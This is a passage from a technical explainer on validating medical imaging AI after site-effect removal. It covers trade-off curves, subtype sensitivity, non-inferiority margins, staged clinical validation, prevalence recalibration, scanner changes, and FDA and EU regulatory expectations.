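Most removal methods have a strength setting, such as λ in gradient reversal. Developers can train the model at several strengths and plot a *trade-off curve*, with the accuracy of a newly trained site probe on one axis and diagnostic performance on the other. The curve can show whether a weaker correction would have kept more diagnostic signal, which a test at one strength can't. Developers need separate curves for hospitals in the training data and for new ones.

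Suppose that removing more hospital-specific variation first lowers the AUC at the training hospitals from 0.93 to 0.88 and raises it at new hospitals from 0.80 to 0.86. Removing even more lowers both to 0.81. The early changes suggest that the model is losing a shortcut, and the later ones that it is losing signs of disease. The best removal strength is near where the AUC at new hospitals peaks. Developers have to find that strength using different hospitals from those in the final test. They also have to train the model several times at each strength to see how much the results vary by chance.

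The curve also depends on how strongly disease is linked to site in the training data. With two equally large hospitals, developers could select patients so that the disease rates are 50% at both, then 40% and 60%, then 10% and 90%. They should keep the number of patients and the overall disease rate the same, so that only the link changes. They would then train a model on each selection and test it on balanced data and on data with the link reversed.

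| What happens as removal gets stronger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis stays the same at training hospitals and improves at new ones | The method is removing technical variation |
| Diagnosis gets worse at training hospitals but better at new ones or with the link reversed | The model is losing a shortcut |
| Diagnosis gets worse everywhere, even when disease and site aren't linked | The method is removing diagnostic signal or damaging the features |
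| Diagnosis gets worse on balanced data only after training with a strong link | The method can't separate the disease from the site |
| With the link reversed, the AUC rises from near 0 to 0.5 and stops | The shortcut has gone, but the model can't detect the disease either |
| Diagnosis doesn't change anywhere | The model wasn't using the site information, or the test is too easy or too small to reveal a loss |

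A probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital can be misleading when disease rates differ between hospitals. If the rates at two hospitals are 10% and 90%, a probe could identify the hospital with 90% accuracy from features that contain only the correct diagnosis. Training separate probes on healthy and diseased patients avoids this problem, although differences in severity can still help a probe identify the hospital.

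### A loss that the average hides

Suppose a subtype makes up 5% of cancers, and a correction lowers the model's sensitivity for it from 80% to 60%. If nothing else changes, overall sensitivity falls by

0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point

The loss is similarly hard to see in the overall AUC, which averages over all diseased patients. If the AUC for this subtype falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the overall AUC falls by only 0.01.

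A test set with 800 cancers would contain about 40 of this subtype. The model finds 32 of them before the correction and 24 afterwards. If overall sensitivity is close to 90%, its 95% interval extends about two points either way, so a drop of one point looks like chance. Looking at the subtype separately reveals a drop of 20 points, but 40 cases don't measure it precisely. The interval around the new sensitivity is

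60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) = 60% ± 15 points

Comparing the same patients before and after the correction helps a little. Suppose that, among 40 patients with the disease, the corrected model misses ten cases that the original found and finds two that the original missed. The estimated loss in sensitivity is 20 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 to 36. This is good evidence of a loss, but the loss could be anywhere from minor to severe.

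The sarcoma study had the same difficulty. Its 280 test slides from the training hospital covered 14 diagnoses, with about 20 slides for each, so one slide changes the accuracy for a diagnosis by about five percentage points.

Features can also lose information about how advanced a cancer is while still separating every cancer from healthy tissue, as in the earlier example of the referral centre. Testing cancer detection alone would miss this loss, so developers should report sensitivity by stage, grade and lesion size, and check whether the features still predict stage and grade among patients with cancer.

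### Deciding in advance how much loss is acceptable

Researchers often report that a correction caused no significant loss, but with few cases, the test may have been unable to detect one. Suppose the corrected model misses five of the 40 cases that the original found and finds five that the original missed. The estimated loss in sensitivity is zero, but the 95% interval still includes a loss of 15 percentage points.

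A *non-inferiority test* avoids this mistake. Before seeing the results, developers and doctors agree on a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The correction passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below this margin. The margin should reflect the harm a missed diagnosis does to patients, so it should be smaller for an aggressive cancer that is curable when found early than for a slow-growing one.

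The margin determines how many cases the test needs. Let *m* be the margin and *d* the share of cases in which the two models give different results. If the correction causes no real loss, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *m*²

cases of the subtype. If the models disagree on 10% of cases, a 10-point margin requires 79 cases and a 5-point margin requires 314. Among unselected patients, 314 cases of a subtype that makes up 5% of cancers would mean collecting about 6,300 cancers. It is usually more practical to look for the rare cases deliberately, from several hospitals so that the subtype doesn't become linked to one site.

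Testing many subtypes increases the number of cases needed. If a harmless correction has an 80% chance of passing for each of 14 subtypes, and the results are independent, it has a 4% chance of passing for all of them. Developers can choose the few subtypes where losing diagnostic signal would do the most harm and collect enough cases for those. For the rest, they can report the intervals without claiming that the signal survived.

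An uncorrected model may score well partly because it recognises the hospital. A good correction would remove that shortcut and lower the score, which could be mistaken for a loss of diagnostic signal. The corrected and uncorrected models should therefore be compared on cases where the hospital doesn't help predict the diagnosis, either within single hospitals or in a set where every hospital has the same disease rate and a similar mix of subtypes.

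## Clinical validation before relying on invariant features

Tests on archived images can show that a correction kept the diagnostic signal at the hospitals that supplied the images. A hospital deciding whether to use the resulting software also needs evidence about its own patients, scanners and doctors. It can start by stating the intended use, then gather this evidence in stages: tests at outside hospitals, a test on local cases, a silent run, a prospective study and monitoring. The large studies that best illustrate the later stages weren't designed to test invariant features, but the same study designs can be used for that purpose.

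### Intended use and outside hospitals

The intended use determines which variation counts as diagnostic signal. Features that no longer separate early from advanced tumours may still be good enough to flag slides for a pathologist, but they would be a poor basis for choosing treatment. The intended use also determines which patients the test should include. If software is meant to find untreated collapsed lungs in the emergency department, X-rays that already show a chest tube are of little use for testing it.

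In its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that medical device manufacturers provide much of this information, including descriptions of the users and clinical workflow and a list of compatible equipment and imaging protocols. If a hospital's scanner isn't listed, the hospital shouldn't assume that invariant features will work on its images.

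The next stage is a retrospective test at outside hospitals, which can expose a shortcut that worked only at the training hospitals. The FDA recommends that test images generally come from sites that played no part in development, and gives at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate. Three is a small number for judging invariance. If the features failed at one hospital in five, a random sample of three hospitals would include no failures 51% of the time (0.8³), and a sample of ten would include none 11% of the time.

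In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection*, Campanella and colleagues (2025) tested a foundation model in this way. They assembled 8,461 slides from several countries and fine-tuned the model to predict mutations in the *EGFR* gene, which doctors use to choose lung cancer drugs. The average AUC was 0.847 on internal test slides and 0.870 at outside centres. The result is encouraging, although an easier mix of specimens could also have raised the outside score.

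The FDA also wants developers to process test images only in ways that match real use. Read strictly, this rules out some test designs that inflate the results, such as giving ComBat the test patients' diagnoses or computing a hospital's average from a year of its slides, unless the finished product will do the same.

Filters that reject poor images need a similar check. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps that detect skin disease with the same diagnostic model. One rejects more images as low quality and appears more accurate, because some of its rejected images were good pictures of difficult cases. A filter used with invariant features could also reject images with unfamiliar stains or rare tumours. If it rejects 10 of 100 cancers and the model finds 81 of the remaining 90, the apparent sensitivity is 90%. Sensitivity falls to 81% if every rejected case counts as an error, as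 the FDA suggests for a worst-case analysis.

### Local cases and a silent run

Outside tests don't show whether a hospital's own images resemble the ones in the study, so the hospital should run the finished software on its stored cases, preferably a consecutive series that doctors diagnosed without the software. This can reveal a stain that the features don't handle, a scanner that misses small lesions, or risk estimates that are wrong for local patients.

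The number of diseased patients limits how precisely the test can estimate sensitivity. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 138 diseased patients, which means about 1,400 consecutive cases at 10% prevalence, or about 280 at 50%. With only 35 diseased patients, the margin of error is 10 points either way, so the test would reveal only a large failure. Adding diseased cases from the archive improves the estimate of sensitivity, but the enlarged sample no longer shows how common the disease is.

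In a *silent run*, the software analyses new patients' images as they arrive, but their doctors don't see the results. Archives often leave out blurred scans, repeat examinations and cases without a clear diagnosis, and the hospital may export live images with different compression or colour settings. A silent run can reveal problems caused by these differences without affecting anyone's care. It also shows whether the site correction works on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

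Campanella and colleagues ran their *EGFR* model silently on new samples from primary tumours and obtained an AUC of 0.890. Nobody acted on the results, so they could only estimate that using the model could avoid up to 43% of rapid molecular tests while maintaining current clinical performance. The silent AUC isn't directly comparable with the earlier averages, which also included metastases.

The hospital also has to follow up patients with negative results. If only positive results lead to a biopsy, cancers that the software missed may not be found during the run, and the software's sensitivity will look too high. For the same reason, it is better to end the run after a set number of confirmed diagnoses than after a set number of weeks.

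### Decisions and outcomes

Doctors who see the results can introduce new errors by trusting a confident score on an image that the features represent badly, or by ignoring correct warnings after too many false alarms. For software that assists doctors, the FDA describes reader studies, which compare how well doctors perform with and without it. A prospective study goes further by measuring decisions and outcomes in actual patients.

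Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI system and 5.7 when they didn't, without recalling more women for further tests. These results are relevant to hospitals because they come from ordinary practice at many sites. But the radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments didn't capture.

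The Swedish MASAI trial avoided that problem by assigning women at random. It compared AI-supported screening of about 53,000 women with standard reading by two radiologists in a group of similar size. Screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, also counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. This difference met the margin the trial had set in advance for judging AI-supported screening no worse than standard reading.

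Interval cancers are especially relevant to invariant features because software that has lost information about severity could raise the detection rate by finding more slow-growing tumours while missing aggressive ones. This would look like an improvement until the missed tumours appeared as interval cancers. The trial provides strong evidence about the system's benefit where it was tested, but it took place in one country and used one type of mammography machine. It therefore provides very little evidence about invariance to scanners, and tests at varied sites are still needed.

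### Why prevalence must return

Even if a model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same everywhere, a positive result doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly calls healthy), used on 1,000 patients:

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are wrong |
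|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (hospital A) | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 30% (A and B pooled equally) | 270 | 70 | 79% | 4.5% |
| 50% (hospital B) | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |

If developers train the model on equal numbers of patients from A and B without including the hospital as an input, it will give a risk of 79% for a positive result at either one. The correct risks are 50% at A and 90% at B. The reported probability needs to account for the hospital's case mix, even if the features don't include it.

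Bayes' rule can be used to add prevalence back in. The odds of disease after a positive result are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. A positive result therefore raises the odds from 1 to 9 to even at 10% prevalence, and from even to 9 to 1 at 50% prevalence.

In the linear classifier *p* = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*), the same correction changes only the constant:

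*b*<sub>new</sub> = *b* + ln( π<sub>new</sub> / (1 − π<sub>new</sub>) ) − ln( π<sub>old</sub> / (1 − π<sub>old</sub>) )

Moving from the pooled 30% to A's 10% lowers *b* by 1.35, and moving to B's 50% raises it by 0.85. The weights and features stay the same, so changing *b* doesn't undo the removal of hospital-specific variation.

The formula assumes class-conditional invariance. If hospital A sees milder cancers and the model detects only 60% of them, a positive result there is correct 40% of the time, not 50%. The formula also gives the wrong answer if the features still reveal the hospital. A model that uses this information may already estimate a 90% probability of cancer after a positive result at hospital B. Adjusting that estimate from 30% to 50% prevalence would count B's high prevalence twice and raise it to about 95%.

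For these reasons the hospital should check the adjusted probabilities against its own cases. If they are still wrong, it can fit two numbers, *a* and *c*, to local diagnoses:

ln( *p*<sub>new</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>new</sub>) ) = *a* + *c* · ln( *p*<sub>old</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>old</sub>) )

Here *a* shifts every estimate up or down, and a value of *c* below 1 makes overconfident estimates less extreme. As long as *c* is positive, this recalibration leaves the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged, so it can't recover a sign of disease that the correction removed. Even features with no diagnostic signal can give well-calibrated probabilities. If the model reports 10% for every patient at hospital A, it can be right on average without distinguishing patients who have the disease from those who don't. Developers therefore need to report calibration together with the AUC or sensitivity.

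The prevalence estimate is also uncertain. If 20 of 200 local patients have the disease, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 6% to 14%, so the chance that a positive result is right could be from 36% to 59%. The estimate also has to come from the patients who will get the test. At Mount Sinai, one figure for the whole hospital would have been wrong for both inpatients and emergency patients.

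### Setting the threshold

If the predicted probabilities are correct, clinicians can set the treatment threshold by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. If a missed case is nine times as harmful, treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%, because 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. This threshold can be the same at every hospital, but the image findings needed to reach it differ. At hospital A, the average patient has a 10% risk, so any finding that raises the risk justifies treatment. At hospital B, where the average risk is 50%, a patient falls below the threshold only if the image lowers the odds of disease by a factor of more than nine.

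A hospital without enough biopsy slots or radiologists to follow up everyone above that threshold may have to set a higher one, and it should work out how many more cases it would miss. Choosing the threshold that scores best on a small local sample is riskier, because the score will look better on that sample than on later patients. The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another.

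### Correcting from the first batch

A new hospital may also need a correction for its scanner or stain. The stomach-slide study found that ten slides can be enough for this correction when it has little effect, but that an unusual first batch can be dangerous when the effect is large.

In the earlier 10-unit example, healthy patients at hospital A had a centred value of −2 and diseased patients 8, with a cut-off of 3. A new hospital might have the same scanner and the same 20% prevalence, but take its first batch from a cancer clinic where 80% of patients are diseased. The batch average would then be 8 instead of the 2 expected across all its patients. If the hospital keeps subtracting 8, its later patients get −8 if healthy and 2 if diseased. Both values are below the cut-off, so the software misses every case. A larger batch from the same clinic would only estimate the same wrong correction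 more precisely.

Updating the correction automatically can also remove diagnostic signal. If pneumonia becomes more common in winter, the average of a feature that responds to pneumonia will rise, and the update will subtract the rise. The update also keeps the corrected feature averages steady, so anyone monitoring them will think nothing has changed.

Scanning the same material on both machines gives a safer estimate of the correction. If a hospital rescans 30 stored slides on its new scanner and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 units, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.4 units. Comparing 30 slides from the old scanner with 30 from different patients on the new one gives a standard error of about 1.7 units, if 20% of patients have the disease and other variation has a standard deviation of 5. The paired comparison is also unaffected by case mix. When pairs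 aren't available, the hospital can use consecutive patients from several weeks and departments, then freeze the correction and test it on new cases before relying on it.

### When the scanner or stain changes

A product that passed every earlier stage can fail when the hospital replaces a scanner, changes its stain supplier or updates its imaging software. The share of positive results is easy to monitor, but a drop in sensitivity can take months to show up in it. A hospital that tests 500 patients a month, 50 of whom have cancer, would expect about 90 positive results from software with 90% sensitivity and specificity. If a new scanner cuts sensitivity to 60%, the expected number falls to 75, but chance alone can move the monthly count by about 17 either way. The fall would probably become clear after two or three months, by which time the software would have missed 30 to 45 additional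 cancers. A rise in cancer prevalence from 10% to 16% would offset the fall completely.

Testing the software on a fixed set of reference slides gives a faster answer. If the hospital rescans slides of 50 known cancers on the new scanner before putting it into use, the software should find about 45 of them, and finding only 30 would be a warning. For a change of stain, the laboratory can cut new sections from stored tissue blocks and stain them both ways. The set should include small and rare lesions, because the software may still find easy cancers after a change that makes it miss difficult ones.

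Reference slides can't reveal a change in the patients, so the hospital also has to compare predicted risks with later diagnoses. If disease has become more or less common among its patients but the reference slides give the same results as before, recalibration may be enough. If sensitivity has fallen on the reference slides, recalibration can't repair the features, and the hospital should stop using the software on that scanner until someone finds the cause.

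### What regulators and reporting standards ask

None of the main US and European rules specifically requires evidence that harmonisation kept the diagnostic signal, but several call for results that could reveal its loss.

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft and isn't binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising it was one of the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. In the draft, the FDA warns that models can learn features of particular scanners or clinical sites that have little to do with the patient's condition. It recommends that manufacturers

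- describe the range of disease severity and subtypes, the imaging equipment and the sites in both training and test data
- break down results by clinical site, equipment and disease variables, as well as by age, sex, race and ethnicity
- explain any normalisation of the images, how they chose thresholds and how they calibrated the output
- explain how patients, prevalence and medical practice at any foreign test sites compare with those in the US.

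This covers much of what a hospital would want, but the FDA's recommendations on model development and validation don't include comparing diagnostic performance before and after normalisation. The FDA also doesn't expect studies to include enough patients for a firm statistical conclusion about a subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. A correction could therefore remove signs of a rare subtype without the results clearly showing the loss. The non-inferiority margins described in the previous section are a stricter test.

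The FDA's recommendations on monitoring depend on how a device reaches the market. Many devices use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for these devices. It may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of the full approval that the highest-risk devices need. A plan can cover changes in disease prevalence, patients and input data. Because many manufacturers don't have to submit one, a hospital can't assume that the manufacturer of an authorised product is checking how it performs locally.

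In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence for a product's intended purpose and continued surveillance after sale. Software that analyses tissue slides comes under a companion regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which also requires evidence of analytical performance. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Providers must examine training and test data for biases and ensure that the data take account of the geographical and functional setting where the system will operate. These duties didn't yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2027, and the European Commission has proposed a later one. None of these laws specifically addresses the removal of site effects, though an assessor could ask about it when reviewing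 the evidence.

Reporting standards list what researchers should publish, but they can't require a product to pass a test. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a 27-item checklist for prediction models, covers the number and location of centres, differences in performance between hospitals, results for key subgroups and any recalibration. STARD-AI (2025), a 40-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers how researchers handled the data and evaluated the AI test, along with bias and fairness. Researchers could follow either checklist without comparing corrected and uncorrected features.

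International regulators are moving in a similar direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers clinical evaluation, deployment, monitoring and real-world performance.

### One model or local adaptation

A single model for all hospitals is easier to validate than one retrained at each hospital. Every hospital contributes evidence about the same model, which matters most for rare diseases that no hospital sees often. If one hospital finds a fault, it can warn the others. A hospital with few diagnosed cases also can't reliably retrain a model or tell whether retraining helped.

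A shared model may fail to use information that is useful locally, such as detail that only the best scanners record. A locally trained model can use this information, but it can also learn shortcuts, such as which ward took an X-ray, that may stop working when the hospital reorganises. If 50 hospitals each retrain the model, there are 50 models to validate, and the MASAI result would not directly support any of them.

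Adaptation doesn't have to mean retraining, though. The options differ greatly in how much local evidence they need:

| What the hospital adapts | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Agreement on harms and capacity, and a check on local cases | Tuning to a small sample |
| Probability | Local prevalence or a few hundred diagnosed cases | Counting prevalence twice |
| Scanner or stain correction | The same patients or tissue on both machines | Removing case mix if the images aren't paired |
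| Classifier weights | Many diagnoses, including rare subtypes | Learning local shortcuts |
| Encoder | A large and varied collection, and full revalidation | Losing signal for other tasks |

The best default is probably a shared encoder and classifier, with probabilities and thresholds adjusted for each hospital. Prevalence differs between hospitals, and adjusting for it takes one or two numbers. A hospital should correct for its scanner only if tests show a problem, and change the classifier only if it still ranks patients poorly after that. In the sarcoma study, several models improved once the training set included slides from outside institutions, which suggests that hospitals could also send difficult cases to the developer to improve the shared model for everyone.

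In the US, manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan to get changes authorised in advance, as the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains. The plan lists the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. According to *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, such plans are optional, and a change that fails the plan's performance criteria can't go ahead under it. Healthcare Dive reported that manufacturers should also state whether a change will be the same on every device or vary by clinical site.

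For invariant features, such a plan could allow a new scanner correction only after a hospital has rescanned a set number of reference slides and sensitivity has stayed within an agreed margin, including for the most dangerous subtypes. It could also require the software to revert to the previous version if the test fails. The FDA doesn't prescribe these conditions, but a hospital can ask for them before it buys the software.
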